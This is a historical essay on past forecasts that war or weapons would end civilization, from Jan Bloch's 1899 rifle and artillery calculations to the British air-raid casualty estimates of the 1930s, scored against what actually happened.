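# Earlier predictions that war or technology would end civilization, and how they were reasoned

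## What was predicted, by whom and when

From the 1890s to the early 1960s, soldiers, scientists, novelists and politicians in Europe and the United States predicted that the next great war would end civilization. Early writers feared rifles and artillery, writers between the world wars feared bombers and poison gas, and writers after 1945 feared the atomic bomb and then the hydrogen bomb. Some offered calculations, while others relied on evidence from a handful of air raids or on the observation that weapons kept getting more destructive. They also disagreed, often without noticing, about what would happen.

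### The events, 1870 to 1962

In *Is War Now Impossible?* (1899), the English abridgment of his six-volume study, the Warsaw banker Jan Bloch argued that the great powers could no longer fight one another without ruining themselves. Statesmen had expected a second war between France and Germany for decades, since Germany defeated France and took Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, and Bloch spent eight years studying what such a war would be like. He compared it with France's war against Prussia and its German allies in 1870–71, the last between great powers in western Europe before 1914. The Spectator, reviewing the book in November 1899, repeated his estimate that the rifle of the 1890s was already five times as deadly as the one French soldiers had carried against Prussia.

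In the same year Tsar Nicholas II of Russia called an international peace conference at The Hague. Eurozine's *Overcoming war* calls Bloch the conference's "intellectual father". Bloch told his English editor, the journalist W. T. Stead, that a council of Russian military experts had found some mistakes in his work but thought no book could contribute more to the conference's success. The delegates agreed on rules of war and a court of arbitration, but not on limiting armaments.

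The First World War (1914–18) brought bombing to cities far from the front. German airships attacked England from January 1915, and heavy bombers followed from May 1917, with London as a main target. German aircraft dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain, killing 1,414 people and injuring 3,416. In the autumn of 1917, more than 300,000 Londoners took shelter. The casualties were few compared with those in the trenches, but the raids provided most of the evidence that British forecasters had in the 1920s and 1930s on how people in a large city behave under bombing. The armies also used poison gas. In 1925 governments signed a protocol at Geneva against its use in war, but they continued to prepare their civilians for gas attacks.

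Between the wars, British writers expected a "knock-out blow", a sudden air attack that would defeat a country within days or weeks. On 10 November 1932, during an international disarmament conference in Geneva, the House of Commons debated disarmament. Clement Attlee, then a Labour opposition member and later prime minister, opened the debate. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay by Ben Landau-Taylor, quotes his warning that "unless air warfare is restrained, civilisation will be wiped out". Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and then a senior member of the Cabinet, gave the most famous speech of the evening, *A Fear for the Future* (Baldwin, 1932). He told the House that "the bomber will always get through", and that the next war would destroy European civilization. The two men largely agreed on the forecast but disagreed about the remedy. Attlee wanted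 to place civil aviation under international control. Baldwin thought the idea needed long investigation, and he doubted that any ban on bombing would survive the start of a war. The House rejected Labour's motion by 402 votes to 44, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament.

The Spanish Civil War (1936–39) supplied new evidence. German and Italian aircraft fighting for General Franco bombed Madrid, then the small Basque town of Guernica in April 1937, and then Barcelona, where three days of raids in March 1938 killed more than a thousand people. In Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* (2008), the historian Brett Holman says the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities helped cause the alarm in Britain during the Munich crisis of 1938.

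In the Second World War (1939–45) the German air force bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, and then London for 57 consecutive nights from 7 September 1940. British and American bombers attacked German and Japanese cities on a much larger scale. The United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and another on Nagasaki three days later. In 1946 the physicist Albert Einstein wrote that the world was drifting "toward unparalleled catastrophe".

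An atomic bomb of the Hiroshima type gets its energy by splitting heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses such an explosion to fuse light atoms, and can be hundreds or thousands of times as powerful. The United States first tested one in 1952. In 1954 a test at Bikini Atoll, in the Pacific, scattered radioactive dust over the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and people began to fear fallout as well as blast. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and the two governments came close to nuclear war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles. The crisis is the best-known near miss, an event that could have led to nuclear war but did not.

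The main predictions fall along this sequence as follows.

| Date | Author | Weapon | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Bloch, banker | Modern rifles, artillery and mass armies | A war between the great powers would destroy all existing political organizations |
| 1912 | Wilhelm Lamszus, teacher (novel) | Massed artillery | The next war would be slaughter by machine |
| 1930 | Olaf Stapledon, novelist (novel) | Poison gas | Gas kills the whole population of Europe |
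| 1932 | Baldwin, politician | Bombers | The next war will wipe out European civilization |
| 1933 | H. G. Wells, novelist (novel) | General war, then disease | War from 1940 to 1950 helps to break up modern society |
| 1938 | British government officials | Bombers | More than a million casualties a month for two months, half of them deaths |
| 1950 | Leo Szilard, physicist | Cobalt bombs | Bombs built for the purpose could spread fallout that stays lethal for years |
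| 1950 | Bertrand Russell, philosopher | Nuclear and other major weapons | By 2000: human extinction, barbarism or a world government |
| 1955 | Russell and Einstein (1955), in *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* | Hydrogen bombs | A war with these bombs might end the human race |
| 1960 | C. P. Snow, novelist and scientist | Nuclear weapons | Without arms control, some will certainly go off within ten years |

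The three novels were not all meant as forecasts. Stapledon wrote that he hoped the future would turn out better than he had drawn it. They still belong on the list because Holman found that fictional and factual writing about bombing were often remarkably similar, and that novelists adopted the experts' speculations and then influenced the public debate with their scenes. A chapter heading in Wells's *The Shape of Things to Come* even places the last cycle of wars between 1940 and 1950.

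Landau-Taylor dates the popular fear that technology would destroy civilization to the years just after 1918. Lamszus's book complicates that date a little. According to *The Great War* (2016), it was a bestseller and caused a political scandal in Germany two years before the war. But it described what future battles would be like and did not predict the end of civilization.

### A terrible war, the end of civilization and human extinction

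That difference matters throughout the history, because forecasters often moved from one claim to a much larger one within a single speech.

A terrible war kills huge numbers of people and may bring down governments, but organized society survives or recovers. The usual prediction of a knock-out blow was of a terrible war in this sense. Holman summarizes the common belief that a huge bomber fleet would cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within hours or days, mass panic would follow, and Britain would have to surrender. A country that has surrendered may be desperate, but it can still have farms, railways, courts and tax collectors.

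The end of civilization here means the lasting loss of organized society over a continent or the whole world. Holman notes that extreme versions of the knock-out blow predicted this, describing a war in which the networks of commerce, transport and social control collapsed and people had to fend for themselves. Baldwin began by claiming that bombers could strike any town near an enemy airfield within five minutes of the outbreak of war. He then argued at length that defense was impossible and that treaties would fail, and ended by predicting that European civilization would be "wiped out". He did not explain why the survivors would be unable to rebuild.

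Human extinction requires a cause that reaches people far from any target, and before 1945 predictions of it appeared mainly in fiction. Russell and Einstein, whose manifesto nine other scientists also signed, distinguished extinction from a terrible war more sharply than most. They wrote that the destruction of great cities would be "one of the minor disasters" of a war with hydrogen bombs, and that the world might recover in a few centuries if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died. They were more afraid of radioactive dust, which rises into the upper air and sinks slowly over a wide area. Because of this dust, they said, such a war "might quite possibly put an end to the human race".

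Some predictions fall between these levels. Bloch spoke of "a catastrophe which would destroy all existing political organisations". Read literally, this means that every government involved would fall, perhaps by revolution. New governments could follow, as they did in France after 1789, and organized life could continue under them. His other word for the outcome, "suicide", is stronger and much less exact. The distinction affects what evidence a prediction needs. Figures on rifles or bomb loads are direct evidence of how many people a war would kill, but using them to predict the end of civilization also requires an argument about recovery.

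### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is a claim about what will happen if something else happens first. Bloch made one when he said of a war between the great powers that "any attempt to make it would result in suicide". If no such war had ever come, nobody could have called the forecast right or wrong. Many forecasts of this type are also warnings, made in the hope that people will listen and the condition will never come about.

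An unconditional forecast says that something will happen, usually by a given date. Russell came close to making one in his essay "The Future of Mankind", which UnHerd (2021) dates to 1950. He wrote that before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would have happened: the end of human life, a return to barbarism after an enormous loss of population, or the union of the world under one government with a monopoly of the major weapons. The political scientist John Mueller quotes the passage in the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018). The forecast had a date and did not depend on a war breaking out, but it was not an unconditional forecast of disaster, since one of the outcomes was peaceful.

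Baldwin's prediction is harder to classify because it combined two forecasts, one that another great war would come and one about its results, and either could be right while the other was wrong. His claim about civilization depended on that war coming, but he spoke of "when" it came, not "if". He told the House that he did not think the world had seen its last great war, though he did not expect another "just yet". He also had some hope that the young men who flew the aircraft would come to reject bombing.

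The two parts combine by multiplication. Where a catastrophe can come about only through war,

chance of catastrophe = chance of war × chance of catastrophe if war comes.

A forecaster can reach an alarming total by overrating either factor. In 1950 many people treated the first, the chance of another world war, as close to certain. According to the historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Mueller cites, no American official then could imagine "that there would be no World War".

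### Calibration, base rates and reference classes

Three forecasting terms help in judging such claims. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often such forecasts come true. A base rate is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. A reference class is the set of past cases someone chooses as comparable to the one at hand.

An invented example shows how these ideas are related. Suppose a military writer in 1930 makes ten forecasts about the next war and is 80 percent confident of each. If eight come true, the writer is well calibrated on that small test. If only three do, the writer was overconfident. One of the forecasts is that a government under heavy attack will surrender. The writer looks up 20 earlier wars and finds that the government surrendered in 5, a base rate of 25 percent. But the enemy reached the capital in only 8 of those wars, and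 the government surrendered in 4 of those 8. If the writer uses just these 8 wars as the reference class, the base rate is 50 percent. The base rate therefore depends on which wars the writer thinks resemble the next one.

Real predictions of the end of civilization are much harder to score. Few forecasters gave numbers. Baldwin treated the outcome as certain ("as it will be"), while Russell and Einstein stressed that none of the experts called the worst results certain, only possible. A single outcome can be strong evidence against a claim of certainty but hardly any against a claim of possibility. There is also no useful base rate, because no war has yet ended industrial civilization across a continent and few wars are comparable.

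An alternative is to count the predictions, which is why people arguing about AI cite this history. Landau-Taylor describes the fear of an AI catastrophe (mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) as the latest in a long line of predicted technological apocalypses that never happened, though he adds that each prediction should be evaluated on its technical merits. Others use the history for practical guidance. In *Notes on 'Atomic Obsession' (2009)*, the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, writing as lukeprog (2019), said he was reading about nuclear weapons to find lessons for governing powerful AI.

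## Jan Bloch's calculation that great wars had become impossible

Bloch based his forecast on measurements. He told Stead that he left moral considerations aside and dealt only in "hard, matter-of-fact, material things". He had no military experience, so he worked from European officers' published firing trials and statistics, and discussed his conclusions with officers in several countries. The English abridgment is a translation of his last volume, which summarizes the rest.

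Bloch argued that modern weapons favored the defender, so battles would not produce a winner. A war without decisive battles would be long, and its armies would number millions. Industrial countries could neither feed themselves during such a war nor pay for it, so it would end in famine, bankruptcy and revolution. He concluded that great wars had become impossible because no government would choose that outcome.

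### Rifles, artillery and the figure of 116

Bloch took his comparison of rifles from a specialist, Professor Gebler, who rated each one against the German Mauser of 1871, set at 100. The French rifle of the 1890s scored 433, the German 474 and the new American one 1,000. Bloch treated these scores as a direct measure of casualties. He wrote that if both armies of 1870 had carried the American rifle, their losses would in theory have been ten times greater.

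The improvements in rifles were real. A soldier could fire twelve times as many shots a minute as in 1870. The new powder gave off almost no smoke, so it no longer spoiled his aim or showed the enemy where he was. Bullets also flew flatter. In 1870, a bullet fired at a range of 650 yards was low enough to hit a standing man along only some 30 to 35 yards of its path. The bullet of the new Mannlicher rifle stayed low enough to hit him along 750 yards.

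Bloch had less evidence from combat. His best example was the Chilean civil war of the early 1890s, in which a company with modern rifles disabled 82 enemy soldiers and a company with old rifles disabled 34. That ratio, about 2.4, is well below the four or five in Gebler's scores for the European rifles.

For artillery he used the work of Colonel Langlois, a professor at the French artillery school. Langlois estimated in 1891 that a shot from a modern gun did five times the damage of a shot in 1870, and that the gun fired two to two and a half times as fast. Bloch gave the combined increase as twelve to fifteen times, although the multiplication gives only ten to twelve and a half. In a later chapter Bloch put the increase for a single French gun at twenty times, again citing Langlois, and then allowed for the growth in the number of guns from 780 to 4,512:

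20 × (4,512 ÷ 780) ≈ 116

Bloch claimed that French artillery was 116 times deadlier than in 1870. The figure describes all the French guns together, and a factor of nearly six comes from France having bought more guns. In conversation with Stead, however, Bloch made the comparison with "the batteries which went into action in 1870", which makes it sound as if the increase applied to each battery.

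He then used the guns' power to estimate deaths and injuries. Artillery had killed or wounded about 9 percent of the men in the armies of 1870, so guns twenty times as powerful would kill or wound 180 percent, which is more men than an army has. Bloch conceded that estimates for the newest guns, twice as powerful again, would be absurd, but he defended the reasoning and said they showed only that states now owned enough artillery to destroy far more soldiers than they could put in the field. The reasoning was wrong, because a gun twenty times as powerful causes twenty times the losses only if the men facing it behave as they did in 1870.

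### Entrenched men and the deadlock

Elsewhere in the book Bloch assumed instead that soldiers under such fire would dig, and this is the strongest part of his case. "The spade will be as indispensable to a soldier as his rifle", he told Stead. A man firing from a trench exposes only his head and hands, about an eighth of his height, while his attacker has to cross open ground upright.

Using figures from the Prussian general Rohne, Bloch considered 10,000 men attacking a fortified position in loose order. Before they had covered 2,200 yards, the defending guns would have fired 1,450 rounds and scattered 275,000 bullets and fragments. About one in 27 of these, or 10,330, would hit someone, which was enough to make the attack fail. In the last 300 yards, 100 men in a trench could disable 336 of 400 attackers. An attacker would therefore need to outnumber the defenders by about eight to one.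 Bloch argued that the attacker's artillery would not solve the problem, because the great powers had guns of similar number and quality, and the two sides' batteries would destroy each other first.

Bloch expected the war to begin with slaughter, as commanders attacked in the old way, and then to settle into "a kind of stalemate". The armies would face each other across a belt of ground a thousand paces wide that nobody could cross alive. Battles would last for days, and both sides would claim victory. The fortresses behind the trenches would each take about 120 days to capture. He cited the Prussian field marshal Moltke, who had thought a new war could not be decided in less than two years.

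The size of the armies made things worse. Germany had used no more than half a million men in France in 1870. If Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy fought France and Russia, the five countries would call up more than ten million men, and over half of the French and German troops would be reservists. Sharpshooters would pick off the officers, and Bloch thought an army without officers soon turned into a mob.

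### From deadlock to famine and revolution

Bloch considered the economic obstacle by far the most serious. He multiplied the cost of keeping one soldier in the field, ten francs or eight shillings a day, by ten million men and got £4 million a day, or £1,460 million a year, for the five powers together. All the wars in Europe from Waterloo in 1815 to the end of the Russo-Turkish War in 1878 had cost about £1,250 million. He predicted that government bonds would lose between a quarter and a half of their value when war broke out, so states would be unable to borrow and would print money. Prices would then rise, and the daily cost of each soldier would go from eight shillings to nearly twenty.

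Food would run short at the same time. Germany's own harvest of 1895 would have left the country without bread for 102 days of the year, and in war it would lose the Russian grain that normally filled much of the gap. Mobilization would take at least half the able-bodied men off German farms. The army would take over the railways, so even the available grain might not reach the cities, where socialism was strongest. Bloch doubted that people there would tolerate doubled food prices, unemployment and higher taxes for long. He also asked whether conscripts with socialist sympathies would hand in their weapons when the war ended, and recalled the Paris Commune, the revolutionary government that held the French capital for two months in 1871.

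### What "impossible" meant

When Stead objected that the argument assumed people could make war, Bloch agreed that they could. He meant that no modern state could expect to defeat an equal opponent on the battlefield, and that even the winner would ruin itself by trying. War was impossible "except at the price of suicide", which he said was perhaps a more accurate way of stating his thesis. The Spectator noted in 1899 that he was using "impossible" in a special sense, meaning that great wars would be impossible if rulers and peoples understood what he was telling them.

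The step from ruin to peace depends entirely on that "if". The reviewer accepted that a long and bloody stalemate was the most likely result of a great war, but suspected "some flaw in this chain of thought". If the facts were so plain, the reviewer reasoned, the governments at The Hague would have agreed on disarmament.

Bloch's own book contained evidence against this step. He calculated that the United States could have bought the freedom of all its slaves for £160 million, but had instead fought a civil war that cost £1,000 million. When a French minister, Burdeau, set up a committee of economists to find out how France would feed itself in wartime, the military authorities objected and the inquiry stopped. Bloch also counted 227 years of peace and 3,130 of war between 1496 BC and 1861. He set all this aside because he thought conditions had changed. "What is the use of talking about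 the past", he asked Stead, when everything that mattered was new? This was a fair argument about rifles and trenches, but a much weaker one about the habits of governments, which firing trials had not measured.

### The officers' replies in 1901

On 24 June 1901, during the war between Britain and the Boer republics of South Africa, Bloch had a paper read for him at the Royal United Service Institution, a forum for military discussion in London. He used the South African fighting to test his argument. At Spion Kop the British could not dig into the rocky ground and lost about 1,500 men. The Boers, well entrenched at Paardeberg, lost 179. Discussion of the paper took two further meetings.

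History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* records the officers' answers to Bloch. Major General Webber complained of "namby-pamby so-called humanitarianism", and Colonel Graves insisted that cavalry had a great future. Colonel Downing of the Royal Artillery argued more convincingly that guns help an attack by keeping down the defenders' fire, which they can do without hitting many of them. Bloch's tables of fragments and wounds left this effect out. Admiral Fremantle disputed Bloch's conclusion, saying that heavy losses had never stopped wars before and that he would not believe weapons could end war until somebody invented one that destroyed whole armies at a stroke.

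Another critic, Colonel Maude, thought Bloch's theory did harm. According to the Timaru Herald's *The Corruption of Our Army* (1901), he blamed newspapers that had taken up Bloch's ideas for making British troops in South Africa afraid of casualties. He saw battle as a test of an army's capacity to bear losses, and did not consider avoiding them a measure of success. In an extract printed in *The Experts in War*, Bloch replied to his military critics that soldiers had judged the Boer War no better than civilians had, and that military training was "antagonistic to original thought".

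The Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 seemed to support the officers. Japanese infantry repeatedly took entrenched positions by frontal attack, and in 1906 a Captain Nash wrote in the Journal of the Royal Artillery that the offensive had always succeeded in that war. History Today notes that the British strategist Basil Liddell Hart later drew the opposite lesson from the same battles, because they had already shown what machine guns, trenches and barbed wire could do. Both readings are partly right. Attacks could still succeed, but with losses that a European war would multiply across a whole frontier.

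### The forecast against the war of 1914–18

The deadlock came within months. By the end of 1914 trenches ran from Switzerland to the North Sea, and no offensive moved them far until the spring of 1918. *Science and the Great War*, written during the war, judged that Bloch's military predictions had largely come true, and asked whether famine, bankruptcy and the break-up of society would follow.

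Even here Bloch made mistakes. He had expected one or two massacres to stop generals from ordering frontal attacks, but they went on ordering them for four years. On 1 July 1916, the first day of the Battle of the Somme, the British army lost about 57,000 men, more than 19,000 of them killed. In the east, where fewer troops held longer lines, armies advanced and retreated over hundreds of miles. Bloch also did not foresee heavy guns firing from hidden positions at targets their crews could not see. He had pictured guns in plain view of the enemy, where 100 sharpshooters could silence a battery from 880 yards in under three minutes. In 1918 the Allies defeated the German army in the field, contrary to Bloch's claim that no decisive war was possible. They used hidden heavy guns much as Downing had described, to keep the defenders under cover while infantry and tanks advanced.

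Bloch correctly predicted that a great war would be long. The First World War lasted 51 months, and the historian Correlli Barnett, quoted by History Today, found that almost all prewar thinkers had expected a short one. But the war's length also counts against the next step in Bloch's argument, because he doubted that any of the five powers could bear the expense of even one year.

No great power stopped fighting in the First World War because it had run out of money. By 1916 Britain alone, which Bloch had left out of his sum, was spending about £5 million a day. Bloch had treated the peacetime bond market as a limit on what a state could raise, but wartime governments also increased taxes, sold war bonds to their own citizens, borrowed from the United States and printed money. Prices rose steeply, as he had predicted, and the debts and inflation troubled Europe for years afterwards.

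His forecast about food was better. As he had predicted, the British blockade and the loss of farm workers left Germany short of food, and hunger and the diseases that came with it killed several hundred thousand civilians. Submarines seriously threatened Britain's food supply in 1917, but the country did not starve. Bloch was most wrong about Russia. He believed it could bear a war better than its neighbors because it exported grain and its peasants could make up for absent men by working on Sundays and holidays. Russia had grain, but its railways and markets failed to bring enough of it to the cities, and bread shortages in the capital helped set off the revolution of March 1917. Bloch had described how food shortages could lead to revolution, but mainly with Germany in mind.

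Revolution came to three of the five powers in his calculation. The tsar fell in 1917, and in the autumn of 1918 the German emperor abdicated and Austria-Hungary broke into separate states. Manfred Sapper's *Overcoming War* (2008), an article in the journal Osteuropa, credits Bloch with predicting revolution in Russia. The English abridgment weakens that claim, because it says the gravest unrest might appear in Western Europe. France and Italy kept their governments through the war, as did Britain, so the catastrophe did not destroy "all existing political organisations", nor did it end civilization. Russia came nearest, with a civil war and then a famine that killed millions, but by the early 1920s a new state governed most of the old empire.

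Bloch's worst error was the last step of his argument, that states would avoid a great war because it would be ruinous. He had gone through the quarrels of Europe and found none likely to cause such a war. He included the "Eastern question", the rivalry over the Balkans and the declining Ottoman Empire, because he thought neither Russia nor Austria could gain enough from fighting over it. The war of 1914 began in the Balkans. Austria-Hungary's leaders believed that leaving Serbia unpunished would endanger their empire, and Germany's leaders feared that Russia would be stronger in a few years. They were comparing war with the consequences of backing down, and most of them expected a short war. Bloch's argument required them to know in advance how ruinous the war would be and to think every alternative less harmful. He underestimated the chance of war, whereas many later forecasters overestimated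 it, but he was fairly close about what a war would be like. The idea that the prospect of ruin would keep the peace returned after 1945 as nuclear deterrence.

### Norman Angell's narrower claim

In *The Great Illusion* (1910), the British journalist Norman Angell argued that conquest no longer paid. A modern country's wealth lay in credit, contracts and trade, so a conqueror who seized it would destroy much of its value and damage his own banks and markets. Angell thought governments might well fight as long as they believed victory was profitable, and he wrote the book to change their minds. People often remember him, wrongly, as another writer who declared war impossible.

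The outbreak of war in 1914 therefore does not refute Bloch's main claim, and the victors' poor finances afterwards gave it some support. But his argument deals only with wars fought for gain. A country resisting invasion, as Belgium and France were in 1914, may have good reason to fight even at a heavy loss.

### What weapons statistics can show

Bloch used figures on the range, rate of fire and penetration of weapons to predict that soldiers would dig in, attackers would need great superiority, and cavalry would lose much of its role in battle. He was largely right, because each prediction followed from the effect of bullets on men in the open.

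The same figures are a poor guide to how many will die. In 1901 Bloch told a London audience that four months of Boer shelling at Ladysmith had killed or wounded no more than 250 people. The besieged had dug in. By Bloch's count, about 5 percent of the German army died in the seven months of the Franco-Prussian War. Of the roughly 13 million men who served in the German forces between 1914 and 1918, about 2 million died, or 15 percent. The comparison is rough, since many of them served for only part of the war. But the First World War lasted seven times as long and was fought with guns that Bloch rated at least twenty times as powerful, and it killed about three times the share of soldiers.

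Bloch could not use statistics of this kind to calculate how much hunger a population would accept, how a treasury would find money or what a cabinet would decide in a crisis. For those parts of his argument he had to rely on his judgment of people and governments, and he stated his conclusions as confidently as he stated the range of a rifle.

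## Forecasts of deaths from air raids

British officials in the 1920s and 1930s also used figures about weapons to predict deaths, but they had far less data than Bloch. They estimated how many tons of bombs an enemy could drop and multiplied that by a fixed number of people killed and injured per ton, called the casualty multiplier. The Air Staff, the senior planners of the Royal Air Force (RAF), set the multiplier at 50 in 1924, and no official estimate went below that for sixteen years.

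### Tons of bombs times fifty

In an official history, *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), the social researcher Richard Titmuss reconstructed the forecast from government files. Its first chapter, *The Expected Attack*, traces how the expected tonnage of bombs rose. The heaviest German raid of the First World War had dropped three tons on London.

| Year of estimate | Expected tons a day | Casualties a day at 50 per ton |
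|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 75 | 3,750 |
| 1924 | 100 on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 | 5,000, then 3,750, then 2,500 |
| 1934 | up to 150 | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 | 32,200 |
| 1939 | 700 for the first two weeks | 35,000 |

In 1937 the Air Staff expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by the spring of 1939, able to carry 2,250 tons of bombs a day. It subtracted a third for bombers that would attack France, and more than half of the rest for British defenses, bad weather and accidents, which left 644 tons. It also thought the Germans might drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours, which at 50 casualties per ton meant 175,000 people killed or injured.

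In the same year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning, assumed that an attack would last 60 days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million. An average of 600 tons a day gives exactly that total:

600 tons × 60 days × 50 = 1,800,000 casualties, one-third of them deaths.

Other departments based their plans on the same multiplier. According to Titmuss's second chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, the Ministry of Health calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office calculated that coffins would require 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass graves and lime instead. A committee on property used a second multiplier, £35,000 of damage per ton of bombs, and estimated £550 million of damage in the first three weeks, about 5 percent of the value of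 all the buildings and contents in the country. The committee took the £35,000 from the worst twelve months of the First World War, although the average for the whole war was £14,250.

### Sixteen night raids

The multiplier came from sixteen night raids on London by German aircraft in 1917 and 1918. The raids killed 270 people and injured 818, and the Air Staff estimated that 21 tons of bombs had fallen. That is about 52 casualties per ton, which the Air Staff rounded to 50. Two daytime raids had caused 121 casualties per ton. The Air Staff left them out, which lowered the multiplier, even though in 1924 it expected three-quarters of the bombs to fall by day.

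Titmuss checked the figures and found several faults. The official history of the air war put the bomb tonnage at about 24.5, not 21. The casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt or killed in a rush for a shelter in the East End. Two raids, by only seventeen aircraft, caused over 40 percent of the casualties. One disaster, at a printing works in Long Acre in central London, killed 38 people and injured 85 (Jones, 2015, *Air-raid casualties in the First World War*).

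Corrections bring the ratio down, but not very far.

| Calculation | Casualties | Tons | Casualties per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Staff | 1,088 | 21 | 52 |
| With the official history's tonnage | 1,088 | 24.5 | 44 |
| Also without shell and crush victims | 930 | 24.5 | 38 |
| Also without Long Acre | 807 | 24.5 | 33 |

The last row tests how much the figure depended on one building, at Long Acre, which changed it by five casualties per ton. It is not a correction, because the people there were real victims of bombing. A planner estimating hospital beds could also justify keeping the shell and crush victims, who needed treatment too, but their number had no fixed relation to the weight of German bombs. The best corrected figure is therefore about 38 casualties per ton, still roughly twice what British cities later experienced. Applying the sample to a different war caused more of the error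 than the mistakes in the sample did.

Titmuss's most important objection was that a fixed multiplier makes sense only if each new ton falls among as many people as the last one did. London's population would shrink as people died, went to hospitals elsewhere or left, and each ton would then hit fewer of them. Many people who used the multiplier expected this. Winston Churchill, then a Conservative member of Parliament outside the government, told the House of Commons in November 1934 that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million Londoners into the countryside. Greater London had about nine million people. If four million had left, the average density would have fallen by more than two-fifths, and the expected casualties per ton should have fallen with it. Bloch had made a similar mistake when he calculated artillery losses as if soldiers would keep standing in the open.

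The Air Staff knew that its estimates were speculative. But Titmuss found that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton of bombs had come from. The Ministry of Health could not challenge the Air Staff, and the government had declined to pay for research into what high explosive did to buildings and people, so other departments treated a rough assumption from 1924 as fact.

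### The evidence from Spain

The planners raised their estimate of casualties per ton of bombs after the first reports from the Spanish Civil War. In the Barcelona raids of March 1938, 42 tons of bombs reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, including 1,000 deaths. At the end of that year, the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department adopted the resulting ratio of 72 casualties per ton. It divided the injured equally between serious and slight cases, apparently without evidence, so each ton was expected to kill 24 people, seriously injure 24 and slightly injure 24.

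About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona. The city had been hit by 730 tons of bombs, which killed 3.5 people and injured 13.7 per ton, a total of 17.2 casualties. Without the March raids the rate was about 14, so those few days had caused some five times as many casualties per ton as the rest of the bombing. This was by far the best evidence available to the planners, because it came from a large, crowded city bombed by modern aircraft over a long period. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether the officials who needed it ever saw it.

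The reported death toll from Guernica misled people in a similar way. The Basque government put it at 1,654. The military historian James Corum divided this by the roughly 40 tons of bombs dropped and got 41 deaths per ton, more than five times the rate he calculated for Hamburg in 1943. Corum (1998), in *Inflated by Air*, thinks 300 to 400 deaths is more likely. He argues that newspapers and politicians accepted the higher number because forecasters had prepared them to expect it. The same thing happened after the German raid on Rotterdam in May 1940. The Dutch embassy in London announced 30,000 dead, but the count after the war was 980.

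### Baldwin's argument that nothing could stop the bombers

The forecasts also depended on most of the bombers reaching their targets. In his 1932 speech, Baldwin explained why he thought they would. Defenders had to divide the air around a town into sectors and search each one. Because bombers flew at 20,000 feet or higher, a sector contained from ten to hundreds of cubic miles of air. At that height, 100 cubic miles covers a patch of ground only about five miles square. If cloud filled it, Baldwin said, no practical number of fighters would have much chance of finding "odd aeroplanes as they fly through it". He concluded that the only defense was to kill the enemy's women and children faster than the enemy killed yours.

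This was a reasonable argument in 1932. Fighter pilots had to find bombers by eye, the new bombers were about as fast as the fighters, and listening devices gave a few minutes' warning at best. The introduction to *The Air Threat*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's reprint of the speech, judges that Baldwin was right because no effective defense yet existed. Few people in Parliament disagreed. In a later debate, described in Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019), Baldwin used his phrase to argue that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, while Labour used it to argue that more aircraft were useless. Baldwin had also told the House in 1932 that the world's air forces should be abolished if possible. Airminded (2007) says this hope kept the speech from being pure despair, and asks why his government did so little about it at Geneva.

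Radar meant that fighter pilots no longer had to patrol 100 cubic miles of cloud to find bombers. British scientists first showed in February 1935 that radio waves reflected from an aircraft could reveal its position, and by 1939 a chain of coastal stations could detect bombers far out over the sea. Controllers on the ground combined the reports and directed fighters toward them by radio. The new Hurricane and Spitfire fighters were also much faster than the bombers. Most of this was secret. When members of Parliament asked Baldwin, by then prime minister, in 1936 whether he still believed there was no effective defense, he replied that "valuable progress has been made" and declined to give details, according to Hansard's *Air Defence*.

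Baldwin made a logical mistake as well as a technical one. Even if some bombers always get through, a defender can win by destroying more aircraft than the attacker can sustain losing. An air force that loses 10 percent of its aircraft on every raid, and cannot replace them, has 35 percent left after ten raids. Losses of this kind led the German air force to give up most daylight bombing of Britain in the autumn of 1940. In October 1943, 291 American bombers attacked Schweinfurt in Germany by daylight without fighters to escort them all the way, and 77 were lost. The Americans stopped such deep raids until they had long-range escorts.

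Baldwin's forecast was much more accurate at night. Few British fighters had effective onboard radar in the winter of 1940–41, and most German bombers reached the cities they were sent to attack. There must therefore be another reason why so many fewer people died than had been forecast.

### The forecast against the raids of 1940–41

German bombing killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the war, seriously injured 86,000 and slightly injured 149,000. These totals include casualties from the flying bombs and rockets of 1944–45. In *Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of his history, Titmuss concluded that a ton of high explosive dropped at night on a large British city in 1940–41 killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen. He put the overall rate at 15 to 20 casualties per ton. In London, the rate ranged from about 3 where fewer than five people lived per acre to about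 20 where more than forty did.

The First World War average for all of Britain, 16 casualties per ton, falls inside the range of 15 to 20 for large cities, and the Air Staff had this average when it chose 50. But the close match is partly luck. Airships dropped more than half of the German tonnage in that war, much of it on open country. Across the whole country, there were 16 casualties per ton in the first war and only about 4 in the second. Barcelona's 17.2 is a fairer success because it also came from a city.

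In *The expected holocaust* (Airminded, 2008), Holman compared the forecast with what happened. He took 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day and 700 tons on each of the next 59, and multiplied by 48, the number of people the Air Raid Precautions Department expected each ton to kill or seriously injure. This gives more than two million casualties in two months. Half of them are serious injuries, so his figures imply about one million deaths, although at one point he calls all two million "fatalities". The predicted attack was about 100 times as intense as the worst month of the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of 1940–41, and about ten times as destructive as all the bombing of Britain in the war, or nearer fifteen times using the official totals.

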